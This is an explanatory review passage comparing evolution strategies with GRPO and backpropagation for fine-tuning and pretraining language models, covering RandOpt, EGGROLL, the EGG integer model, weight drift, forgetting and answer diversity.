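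This model also implies that sideways movement is harmless in the long run only in perfectly flat directions. When steps are small, movement in each curved direction eventually lowers the reward by about the same amount, because the weights wander further in flatter directions. A direction with a twentieth of the curvature takes about 20 times as long to reach that loss. A population of 30 may therefore be enough for 500 updates but not for a much longer run with the same step size.

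Liang and colleagues also tested random perturbations of Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on three sets of questions. As the models got larger, small populations of perturbed copies still included some that improved the reward. This is consistent with their hypothesis that a small number of directions are curved, but the evidence is indirect because they did not measure the curvature in all directions.

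### Random guessing near pretrained weights

If small random changes often improve a pretrained model, it may be possible to fine-tune it without a sequence of updates. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested how often such changes help, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 1,000 random perturbations of each model, with noise five times as large as in the Countdown experiments, and counted how many improved its accuracy by various margins. The share rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most perturbations helped.

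Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbed copies of a language model on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing. The copies that improved most on one task often got worse on others, and this specialisation was stronger in larger models.

Gan and Isola then turned guessing into a training method called RandOpt. It makes several thousand randomly altered copies of a model, tests them all, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most of their comparisons, on models with up to 8 billion weights. One run reached 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes on 200 processors, because all the copies could be tested at the same time.

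Most of that success depends on the voting. RandOpt did much worse when it used only its best copy. It also runs 50 models to answer each question, while the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison gave a single answer. When Gan and Isola let the other methods vote over 50 answers, PPO, GRPO and ES all reached about 79% on Countdown with the model OLMo-3-7B. Training one model on the answers of the best 50 avoids having to run all 50 for each question. For Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the full group and 79.8% for the original model.

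Some of the improvement was also only in formatting. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, RandOpt gained about 31 percentage points. About 19 of them came from questions where the original model had found the right number but written it in a format that the strict marking program rejected, and another 12 came from questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's improvement came from formatting too.

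Such and colleagues had similarly concluded from Atari games that when random search rivals a leading method, the task may be easier than it looks. Gan and Isola apply this point to fine-tuning as a whole, arguing that after enough pretraining, it matters little whether the developer uses gradients, evolution or guessing. Their results suggest a limit to this, because the benefits of more guesses and larger models levelled off. Further improvement may require a search that moves away from the starting weights, as ES and GRPO do.

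### Progress when every copy is worse

Dailey and colleagues found that most of ES's progress does not fit the simple account that Gan and Isola's results suggest, in which ES finds copies that are better than the current model and moves towards them. At the start of their runs, many perturbed copies did better than the current model, which they call the parent. Partway through training, the share of better copies fell to about zero, yet the parent continued to improve.

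The experiments on this effect used Qwen2.5-7B with 4 × 4 Sudoku and Countdown. The settings were the same as in the original Countdown experiments (30 copies, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and 500 updates), except that each copy answered all 800 training problems at every update. This made the scores more accurate and the effect easier to see. The effect also appeared in OLMo 2 7B.

Dailey and colleagues first tested how perturbation size affects the score. They took saved versions of the model from different points in training, generated 300 random directions and tested each at nine sizes, from a tenth of the normal σ to twice that σ. Before fine-tuning, larger perturbations made the scores more varied but barely changed their average. After 100 updates, larger perturbations clearly lowered the average. By the end of the Sudoku run, copies perturbed at the normal σ scored several standard deviations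 below the parent.

Smaller perturbations sometimes still produced a better copy, but the model improved much more slowly when Dailey and colleagues trained it with a tenth or a quarter of the normal σ. At these sizes, erratic fluctuations in accuracy hide most of the difference between good and bad directions.

In the second test, Dailey and colleagues compared the scores of the same 300 directions across all nine perturbation sizes to see whether bad copies still carry useful information. If they do, a direction that does relatively well at a large size should also do relatively well at a small one. The scores at large and small sizes were significantly correlated, even where every large perturbation was worse than the parent. The correlation weakened as the sizes grew further apart but remained positive in most cases.

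This is possible because random perturbations with billions of components are almost exactly the same length. With 7 billion weights and a σ of 0.001, the length is about 84 and typically varies by less than 0.001. If the reward curves downwards about equally in most directions, every copy loses about the same amount of reward. Standardising the scores removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between copies.

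Suppose the parent solves 70% of the problems, one copy solves 52% and another solves 48%. Both copies are much worse than the parent, but their standardised scores are +1 and −1. ES therefore moves the parent slightly in the direction of the first copy's perturbation and away from the second's.

At these settings, an update is about 11 times shorter than a perturbation, partly because the step size is small and partly because the random movements of the 30 perturbed copies largely cancel. Losses from curvature grow with the square of the distance, so the update loses about 1/120 as much as a typical copy. If the copies lose 20 percentage points to curvature, the update loses less than 0.2 points. The update can still move about half as far along the gradient as a typical copy does.

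In the third test, Dailey and colleagues used only the best of the 30 copies at each update instead of averaging. They shrank that copy's perturbation to the length of a normal ES update and moved the parent in that direction. The model improved over 500 updates, but clearly less than with ordinary ES.

A mathematical model predicts that, on a straight slope, following the best of 30 randomly altered copies gives roughly 37% as much progress as averaging all 30, if both updates have the same length. The best copy's direction has about twice the typical component along the gradient, but averaging keeps the useful part of all 30 directions and reduces the sideways movement by a factor of about 5.5. The other 29 copies also contain information, including the worst ones, which show which directions to avoid.

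Averaging also explains why 30 copies can be enough. Dailey and colleagues calculated updates from populations of different sizes and measured how much each update improved the Sudoku model. The improvement rose with population size and levelled off at around 30 copies. For each unit of movement along the gradient, an update from 30 copies still moves the model about 15,000 units sideways, but with that many copies the sideways movement reduces the reward very little.

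This plateau applies to a fixed step size. With more copies, the updates are less noisy, so a developer could take larger steps. In Dailey and colleagues' equations, the gain from one update grows in proportion to the population if the developer chooses the best step size each time. A population of 30 is therefore enough for steady progress, but a larger one could progress further per update without needing more trials in total.

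ES in this form lacks a basic part of ordinary selection, the survival of a successful variant, which Campbell called selective retention. With strict selection, the one-network search that Whitelam and colleagues analysed would reject all 30 copies here and keep the parent. A genetic algorithm that always carries its best network forward would also keep the parent unchanged. ES discards all the copies and builds a new, untested model. The variation is still blind and the scores still determine the direction of change, but no copy has to improve on the parent.

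Dailey and colleagues call this method a new paradigm, different from both gradient descent and other evolutionary methods. Their own analysis gives a less dramatic interpretation, in which each update is a step along the gradient plus a large amount of random noise. Zhang and colleagues described ES on digits the same way. The new findings are that a large language model can tolerate so much noise and that the method keeps working where selecting better copies would fail.

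### Dependence on pretraining

All of these experiments started with language models already trained by gradient descent, so the results show that ES can adjust a capable model, but not that it could create one from scratch.

Gan and Isola tested whether RandOpt depends on pretraining. When they applied it to language models with random weights, accuracy stayed close to zero at every model size. Among pretrained models, RandOpt did not improve a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights and helped a Qwen model with 0.5 billion only slightly. Large improvements began at about 1.5 billion weights.

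They found the same dependence in a small network that predicts how a curve will continue. They trained it in three ways and then tried 1,000 random perturbations, looking for one that would continue a straight line correctly:

- With no pretraining, small perturbations hardly changed the predictions, and none came close to the line.
- After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different perturbations continued the line in different ways, and some of them were right.
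- After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, so perturbations could not improve it.

Random changes helped only when pretraining had given the network a range of abilities that a small change could bring out. RandOpt is a weaker search than ES because it never builds on earlier improvements, so its failure on untrained models does not prove that ES would fail too.

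The Countdown results also depend heavily on the starting model. The seven models rank in almost the same order by accuracy before fine-tuning and after ES. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B change places, and they finish within a percentage point of each other. Pretraining matters in a similar way for reinforcement learning, which is one reason comparing ES with GRPO reveals little about how ES compares with gradient descent in pretraining.

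Dailey and colleagues trained one network, with 60,000 weights, from random weights. It learned to recognise MNIST digits with 16 copies per update. It also improved while nearly all its copies were worse than the parent, so that effect does not require pretraining. However, this network was more than 100,000 times smaller than their language models, and its task was much easier than learning a language.

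A fine-tuning run also gives ES very little information. Each Countdown run produced 15,000 scores. If each score is the number of correct answers out of 200, it contains less than 8 bits, so the whole run provides at most about 14 kilobytes of information about the task. The weights of a 3-billion-parameter model take up several gigabytes. Those 14 kilobytes can be enough to change how a model uses what it learned in pretraining, but they are far too little to supply its knowledge of language and arithmetic.

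## Experiments on training language models from scratch without gradients

ES can also pretrain small language models from random weights, but backpropagation does so far more efficiently. In the closest comparison, two networks with about 8 million weights were each trained for the equivalent of 50 hours on one graphics processor. The network trained by backpropagation typically gave the correct next character a probability of 36%, compared with 12% for the one trained by random perturbations.

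EGGROLL uses the largest populations in these experiments. Sarkar and colleagues published this form of ES in November 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. It can score a million copies of a network before each update, about 700 times as many as Salimans and colleagues used.

### Fitting a large population onto a GPU

Graphics processors (GPUs) do arithmetic much faster than they read memory. An H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. During ordinary inference, which means running a network without training it, the GPU processes many inputs together so that it can read each weight once and use it for every input. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, Sarkar and colleagues calculated that 324 inputs are enough to keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy.

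Ordinary ES loses this advantage because every copy has different weights. The GPU has to read 67 million numbers for each copy's version of the matrix and uses each number for only one multiplication and one addition. That is less than one operation per byte, however many copies run together, so more than 99% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by testing each of their 30 copies on many questions, but that approach suits small populations better.

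EGGROLL builds each perturbation from two short lists of random numbers, A and B. It changes the weight in row i and column j by σ × Aᵢ × Bⱼ. For the matrix above, this takes 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. If x is the list of inputs to the layer, each copy's output is:

output = (original weights × x) + σ × (B · x) × A

The first part uses the same weights for every copy, so the GPU can calculate it for the whole population together. The second part requires calculating B · x, which is a single number, and multiplying the list A by it. This adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic. A population of 352 copies is enough to keep the GPU busy.

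A matrix made from two lists has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. The update can have a higher rank because it is a score-weighted sum of many such matrices. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (1, 0) produce a 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, while (0, 1) and (0, 1) produce one with its only 1 in the bottom right. The sum of these matrices has rank 2, so no single pair of lists can produce it. Each extra copy can raise the rank of the sum by one, so a population of 8,192 can give the large matrix a full-rank update.

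In a speed test on a single layer of this size, EGGROLL ran at 91% of the speed of pure inference and roughly a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES with a separate perturbation for every input. The test used random numbers generated in advance, and generating them during the run makes EGGROLL slower. EGGROLL makes each trial much faster but does not reduce the number of trials ES needs.

### Tests on games and reasoning

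To check whether the simpler perturbations make learning worse, Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with ordinary ES on 16 reinforcement-learning tasks, including games, puzzles and simulated robots. Both methods trained networks with three layers of 256 units. For each task, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings per method, then ran each method's best combination ten times. EGGROLL did better on seven tasks, about equally well on seven and worse on two. On three further tasks that require several agents to cooperate, it trained up to 2.4 times as fast as ordinary ES and achieved similar results.

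They also compared EGGROLL with GRPO, the policy-gradient method from the previous section, for fine-tuning language models. On the Countdown arithmetic task, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. EGGROLL also did better on the GSM8K mathematics questions, using a model with 7 billion weights.

Part of this lead comes from generating more answers at once on each GPU. Both models were versions of RWKV-7, a recurrent design whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. In the GSM8K test, this let EGGROLL generate 1,024 answers at once per GPU, while GRPO, which needs extra memory for training, generated 32. The result shows that EGGROLL can be faster on this kind of model, but it does not show that EGGROLL learns more from each answer.

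EGGROLL raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model of the more common transformer type, from 28.0% to 41.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. A comparable reinforcement-learning run published by another group reached the same average, though EGGROLL was 8 points ahead on one benchmark and 9 behind on another. Like the results of Qiu and colleagues, this suggests that evolutionary search performs roughly as well as reinforcement learning.

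### A language model made of whole numbers

For pretraining, Sarkar and colleagues designed a small language model called EGG, which would be hard to train by backpropagation. It has six layers, each 256 units wide, and about 4.9 million weights. It reads text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predicts the next byte. It is recurrent, so it carries a summary of the earlier text from each byte to the next.

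All of EGG's weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and the model never uses fractions, even during training. Most networks apply a nonlinear activation function between layers, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer. EGG has no such functions and instead gets its nonlinearity from clipping, which replaces any result beyond ±127 with the nearest limit.

Each update has four steps:

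1. Every copy reads 100 bytes from MiniPile, a collection of text, continuing from where it stopped at the previous update.
2. Its fitness is the logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next byte.
3. The copies come in mirrored pairs, and the program records only which member of each pair did better.
4. For each weight, the program adds up the perturbations, counting those from better copies as positive and those from their mirror images as negative. If the total passes a threshold, the weight moves by one unit in that direction. Otherwise it stays the same.

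The threshold rises during training. In the current version of the paper, nearly all the weights change at first, but only about 6% do after 1,000 updates.

The experiments measure loss in bits per byte. Guessing at random among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8, and each one-bit reduction doubles the typical probability of the correct byte. The first version of the paper tested populations from 64 to 262,144. Training was stable, and each eightfold increase in population cut the loss by about 0.4 bits. The largest population reached 3.41 bits per byte on test text, a typical probability of about 9% for the correct byte.

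With 262,144 copies reading 100 bytes each, one update processes about 26 million bytes, which takes about 2.6 seconds at the reported speed of 10 million bytes per second on one H100. Sarkar and colleagues reported on their project page that large populations did about as well when 512 copies shared each passage as when only two did. With 512 copies per passage, an update needs only about 51,000 bytes of distinct text.

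### The gap to backpropagation

The current version of the paper takes this sharing further by training every population, from 2 to 1,048,576, on 16 passages per update. A population of 2, a single mirrored pair as in MeZO, did much worse than larger ones. The largest reached 3.40 bits per byte. Sarkar and colleagues trained a transformer of the same depth and width by backpropagation, using the same number of passages per update, and it reached 3.58.

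EGGROLL therefore did better with the same amount of data per update, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Even this ratio probably overstates its efficiency. Each update took about a million forward passes, roughly 22,000 times the arithmetic of backpropagation on 16 passages, which takes the equivalent of 48 forward passes. The ratio in GPU-hours is probably smaller because 16 short passages leave most of a GPU idle during backpropagation, while a million copies of the model fill it.

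The transformer was also a weak baseline because it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and a very small batch. The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, a variant of Adam. The result shows that extra computation can partly make up for scarce data, but not how well backpropagation could do with the same computation.

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, 2026) made that comparison with recurrent networks of about 8.4 million weights. They trained them on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using 64 mirrored pairs of perturbations per update. The table shows their losses converted to bits per byte.

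| Training method | GPU-hours | Loss | Typical probability of the correct byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 50 | 1.47 | 36% |
| Perturbations | 50 | 3.06 | 12% |
| Perturbations | 172 | 2.81 | 14% |
| Perturbations, 256 small networks trained separately | 41,900 | 2.47 | 18% |

None of the perturbation runs reached the loss that backpropagation reached in 50 hours, so the gap can't be expressed as a ratio of compute. The last run used more than 800 times as many GPU-hours, and its loss was still a full bit higher. The hardware and training settings differed between the methods, but the perturbation runs also had an advantage. Their last layer, which turns the network's state into a prediction, learned from exact slopes, which are easy to calculate there. Only the rest of the network learned from perturbations.

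Chaubard and colleagues also trained a version of EGGROLL on the same text, using ordinary fractional numbers and a population of 1,048,576. After 141 GPU-hours, its loss on a separate test set was 3.19 bits per byte. Their simpler method reached 2.89 after 152 hours, but it trained a different type of recurrent network.

Larger populations did not help when the total budget was fixed. Runs of about 150 GPU-hours with 64, 256 and 1,024 mirrored pairs reached losses of 2.89, 3.04 and 2.89. The run with the smallest population made 30,000 updates and the run with the largest made 839, partly because the larger runs spent time sending data between GPUs. In the EGGROLL experiments, by contrast, each eightfold increase in population required eight times as much computation per update, so the steady fall in loss does not show that large populations are the best use of a budget.

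Chaubard and colleagues got better results by splitting the network into two half-sized networks, training them on different kinds of text and averaging their predictions. This reduced the loss from 2.89 to 2.54 with about the same amount of compute. Each half has its own score, so perturbing one adds no noise to the estimate for the other. However, the halves cannot learn from each other.

Splitting had the opposite effect with backpropagation. After 50 GPU-hours, one network had a loss of 1.47, two half-sized networks had 1.55 and eight smaller ones had 1.71. An exact gradient has no perturbation noise to remove, so separating the parts only prevents them from learning together.

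### Larger models and forward passes

Other researchers have tried pretraining without backpropagation on larger models. *EA4LLM* (2025) describes a method that, like EGGROLL, uses the log-probability of the correct text as fitness and perturbs all the weights, but without mirrored pairs. Chaubard and colleagues mention KronZO, which pretrains the small version of GPT-2 with structured perturbations, and a 2025 study of a model with 20 million weights.

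*Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a single mirrored pair per update on models the size of the larger GPT-2 versions. These models predict tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so random guessing gives a loss of about 10.8. A model with 355 million weights stalled near 8.5, while the same model trained with AdamW fell below 3.0. A model with 770 million weights reached 8.01 after 20,000 steps, compared with 2.84 when trained with AdamW.

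The first model essentially stopped improving after the first few thousand steps, so training it for longer at the same settings would probably not have closed the gap. Ma and colleagues measured how well the updates aligned with the gradient, and the results matched the theory. The typical alignment was about 0.00004 in pretraining and about 0.0009 when they fine-tuned the same model by adjusting only 790,000 parameters.

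They conclude that pretraining fails because it has to change every weight. That may be right, but the measurement alone does not prove it, because MeZO can fine-tune all the weights of a large model with equally poor alignment. The training runs are stronger evidence, but they used only one pair per update, so they do not show what a large population could do.

Combining the two methods did not necessarily help either. A model trained with perturbation estimates mixed into the exact gradient finished with a loss of 3.37, worse than with the exact gradient alone. Ma and colleagues got better results by using backpropagation to find the direction each weight should move and perturbations to set how far it moved. They ran 512 mirrored pairs of perturbations per step to estimate how sharply the loss curves for each weight, then took smaller steps where it curves more. With this method, the 770-million-weight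 model matched AdamW's final loss in about 4 hours instead of 7.5.

That time does not include the 1,024 additional forward passes per step, because Ma and colleagues assume these would run on otherwise idle machines. A method that estimates the same curvature by backpropagation made almost identical progress per step but took about 8 hours, because the extra work ran on the training machines. Perturbations are useful here mainly because they can be run on spare hardware.

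### Why the population trend does not extend to large models

In the first EGGROLL experiments, the loss fell steadily as the number of copies grew. If this trend continued, going from 3.41 to 1.47 bits per byte, the level that backpropagation reached on FineWeb-Edu, would take about 24,000 times as many copies, or roughly 6 billion per update. This estimate is rough because the two datasets differ. Sarkar and colleagues noted that the trend must eventually break because the loss cannot fall below zero.

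Their later results suggest that the trend can break down much sooner if the amount of data stays small. Quadrupling the population from 262,144 should have reduced the loss by about 0.27, but the run with a million copies reached 3.40, almost the same as before. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since the later one used only 16 passages per update. In further tests, an update needed about one passage for every 4,096 copies to get nearly the full benefit of a large population, which means 256 passages for a million copies. With only four passages, populations of 262,144 and 1,048,576 gave nearly identical results.

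A more basic problem is that the trend comes from a single size of network. A larger network needs a larger population to keep the noise constant, and each copy takes more computation. Chaubard and colleagues point out that if the population and the computation per copy both grow in proportion to the number of weights, the computation per update grows with the square of that number.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights, using the same ratio of copies to weights as in the largest of the first EGG runs. The model would be about 20,600 times as large as EGG, so each update would need 5.4 billion copies. At 100 tokens per copy, each update would process 540 billion tokens and take about 400 million times as much computation as an EGG update. With backpropagation, processing the same amount of text would take only about 20,600 times as much computation for the larger model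 as for the smaller one.

This calculation could be too pessimistic. If the effective dimension of pretraining grows more slowly than the number of weights, a much smaller population might be enough, as seems to happen in fine-tuning. However, none of these experiments measured that dimension, and results from models that are already pretrained are a poor guide to it. To settle the question, researchers would need to train models of several sizes and find the best population size for each at a fixed budget.

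### Where backpropagation does not apply

ES may still be useful for models that backpropagation cannot train directly, such as EGG, which uses whole-number arithmetic. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to a weight, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Developers can get around this by keeping fractional values during training and rounding them for use. ES can train the whole-number model itself, which could suit simpler chips that use less energy. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to repair a 7-billion-weight model after converting its main weight matrices to whole numbers. At first the converted model could not solve any GSM8K problems, but training it to imitate the original restored some of its ability.

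ES might also be useful for training recurrent networks. Backpropagation needs more memory as the passage gets longer, whereas ES needs to store only the network's current state and can update the weights partway through a passage of any length. Sarkar and colleagues did not compare EGG with the same network trained by backpropagation, so their results don't show how much this helps. In Chaubard and colleagues' experiments, backpropagation trained recurrent networks well on passages of 1,024 bytes, so any advantage for ES would have to come from longer passages.

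ES can also train systems with parts that have no gradients, such as a calculator, a database or a market simulator. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to fine-tune a model to sell shares in a simulated stock market, and its average profit rose from about 4,700 to 12,000. They trained it on a single period of trading in one company's shares, so the result does not show that it would make money at other times. Reinforcement learning can also handle an outside simulator, but ES can train a network with such a component in the middle. Sarkar and colleagues list such networks as future work.

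The score can also lack a gradient. One example is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Sarkar and colleagues used it directly as the fitness for a model with 1.7 billion weights, with K set to 4. Pass@K improved, and the model's answers became more varied. When the researchers rewarded single answers instead, the model increasingly repeated the same answer.

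## What the finished networks look like under each method

In fine-tuning, ES and reinforcement learning often reach similar accuracy but produce different models. ES moves the weights about a hundred times as far as the reinforcement learning method GRPO does, and its models tend to keep a wider range of answers. Researchers disagree about whether the extra movement damages abilities the model already had. The evidence on networks trained from scratch comes mostly from very small ones.

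### Similar accuracy, very different weights

Hoy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on four tasks: the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task had 200 training examples. ES tested 30 copies per update, and GRPO sampled eight answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of new questions the model answered correctly.

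| Task | Before fine-tuning | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

On each task, ES scored 600,000 answers in 100 updates, while GRPO scored about 40,000. Hoy and colleagues estimate that 100 ES updates took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and 300 took 11 times as much. The table therefore shows that both methods can reach similar accuracy, but not that they are equally efficient.

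Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates per task, and measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. After Countdown, ES had moved the weights by 87.3 and GRPO by 1.0. After all four tasks, the distances were 173.0 and 1.84. ES changed nearly every weight, whereas GRPO left about 88% of them within 0.00001 of where they began.

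The two methods also moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between their total weight changes was 0.0001 after the first task and 0.00027 after the fourth. Two random directions in a space of four billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the measured cosines were larger than chance but still tiny.

Even so, no region of poor performance separates the two solutions. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two finished models in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%. Accuracy changed smoothly from one model to the other, and some mixtures did better than both. The mixtures would have performed badly if the models had been in separate valleys of the loss.

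Another test moved the original model's weights in a straight line along the total weight change each method produced. Along the GRPO line, accuracy on the training task rose within a very short distance, then fell soon after the model passed the trained weights. Along the ES line, accuracy rose gradually over a much longer distance.

### A random walk in flat directions

Hoy and colleagues explain these results by dividing the directions in weight space into a few that affect the task and a vast number that do not. In a direction that has no effect, the scores contain no useful information, so each ES update is a random step. Nothing pulls the weights back, and the steps add up to a random walk:

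squared distance = α² × T × d / N

Here α is the step size, T the number of updates, d the number of weights and N the population size. With a step size of 0.00075, 100 updates, 4.02 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 86.8, and the measured distance is 87.3. For 400 updates it gives 173.7, and the measured distance is 173.0. The formula matches these measurements without using any information about the task, so nearly all the distance that ES covers is noise and not learning.

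Gradient descent doesn't move the weights in flat directions because there is no slope to follow. In longer runs on a single task, the distance under GRPO levelled off after about 50 steps, while the squared distance under ES grew steadily for all 500 updates. The main exceptions were the small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers. Many of these moved quickly at first and then stopped, as they would if the loss curved enough in those directions to hold them in place.

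The hundredfold gap therefore depends on the population size and step size used in ES. According to the formula, a population ten times as large would shorten the distance by a factor of about three, and halving the step size would halve the distance for the same number of updates.

The random walk explains how far ES moved the model's weights better than the direction it moved them. If ES made the same useful change as GRPO and only added noise, the cosine between their weight changes after Countdown would equal the ratio of the two distances, 1/87 or about 0.011. The measured cosine is about a hundred times smaller, so ES reproduced only about 1% of GRPO's movement. Either most of GRPO's movement is also irrelevant to the task, or the two methods improved the model through different changes.

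### Whether the drift erases other abilities

Weight changes that don't affect the training task may still affect other tasks. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. With ES, accuracy on Countdown was close to its peak after about 200 updates, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

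Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting under ES to the size and spread of its weight changes. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. They acknowledge that they measured forgetting on only one other task and that a population larger than 30 would have made the updates less noisy.

Hoy and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. After training on all four tasks in turn, the ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

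ES was worse than GRPO at preserving performance on the first task, Countdown. Averaged over three runs, accuracy with ES fell from 74.5% just after training on Countdown to 64.9% at the end of the task sequence, although the runs varied widely. With GRPO it rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

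Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that moving the weights a long way necessarily causes forgetting. They trained three models on the GSM8K mathematics questions and tested them on five other tasks, including programming and general knowledge. ES moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO. Yet the three models' average accuracy on the other tasks changed by only 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 percentage points with ES, compared with +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 with GRPO. Ba and colleagues suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues found came from overfitting, because Abdi and colleagues had trained their model on only 200 examples.

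The evidence for overfitting is indirect. Ba and colleagues used more training data, but they also used different tasks and a step size one third of Hoy and colleagues', so we can't tell from their results which difference prevented the forgetting. Drift alone can also do harm. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights in random directions, its performance on other tasks declined much as it did along the ES direction. Overfitting cannot explain that decline, because a random direction contains no information about the training examples.

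These findings are compatible if a model can tolerate some drift but loses abilities once the drift passes a certain point. That would also explain why the length of training matters. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, 300 ES updates per task clearly damaged skills learned earlier, while 100 did much less harm. A developer can therefore avoid some forgetting by stopping when the model no longer improves on the new task.

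### How many of the changes matter

Ba and colleagues also tested which of the weight changes improved the model. They took models trained with ES, reset every change smaller than a threshold to zero, and measured accuracy again. The table shows the results on GSM8K for two of the models.

| Model | Share of changes reset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 73.4% |
| | 79% | 73.0% |
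| | 92% | 72.1% |
| | 98% | 70.7% |
| | All (original model) | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 81.7% |
| | 78% | 81.6% |
| | 93% | 78.4% |
| | 98% | 77.9% |
| | All (original model) | 77.7% |

In both models, the largest fifth or so of the changes preserved most of the improvement. The test was uninformative for Qwen2.5-7B, because ES had left that model slightly less accurate than before training.

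The experiment by Ba and colleagues shows that a developer can discard most of the changes ES makes, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that the benefits come from a small subset of larger changes. The same result could occur if the useful part were spread evenly over all the weights. Suppose each weight's total change is a tiny useful part plus much larger, normally distributed noise. Where the noise happens to point the same way as the useful part, the total is slightly larger and more likely to pass the threshold. The largest fifth of the changes would then keep about two thirds of the useful part, which could be enough to preserve most of the gain.

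### One reliable answer or many different ones

The finished models can also differ in pass@K, the chance of at least one correct answer in K attempts, which can fall while single-answer accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5%. Its average accuracy is 32.5%, and it has about an 81% chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 32 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 1%, average accuracy rises to 48%, but the chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 32 attempts falls to about 28%.

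Ba and colleagues measured both figures for ES and GRPO, using settings that gave the two methods about the same amount of computation. They trained three models on GSM8K and averaged the results over six tasks. They trained a fourth model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, on harder mathematics problems and averaged its results over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | One answer: before | GRPO | ES | Best of 32: before | GRPO | ES |
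|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO did better on single answers for all four models, and ES did better when the model had 32 attempts, but the differences were modest. With 32 attempts, ES led GRPO by 0.9 to 3.4 points, and on Qwen2.5-7B, ES barely changed the original model's result.

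In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights and with up to 128 attempts per question. On GSM8K, ES usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. The researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, where Qiu and colleagues developed the ES method used in these experiments.

For each method, Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems that only the fine-tuned model solved (gained) and those that only the original model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved (lost).

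| Benchmark | ES gained | ES lost | Reinforcement learning gained | Reinforcement learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

These counts indicate that ES does not preserve variety simply by changing the model's behaviour less, since in this comparison it gained more problems than reinforcement learning and lost fewer. On more than a quarter of the problems that reinforcement learning lost, the model it trained gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers were usually more varied, so further attempts had a better chance of success.

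More varied answers can help even when nobody can check which one is correct. Hayes and colleagues sampled many answers to each question from each model and took the most common one. As the number of answers grew, ES overtook reinforcement learning on the mathematics benchmarks.

This loss of variety is well known in reinforcement learning. Each update makes rewarded answers more likely, and already common answers receive the most rewards. A rare but correct approach may never appear in the small group of answers that GRPO samples, so its probability shrinks as the probabilities of other answers grow.

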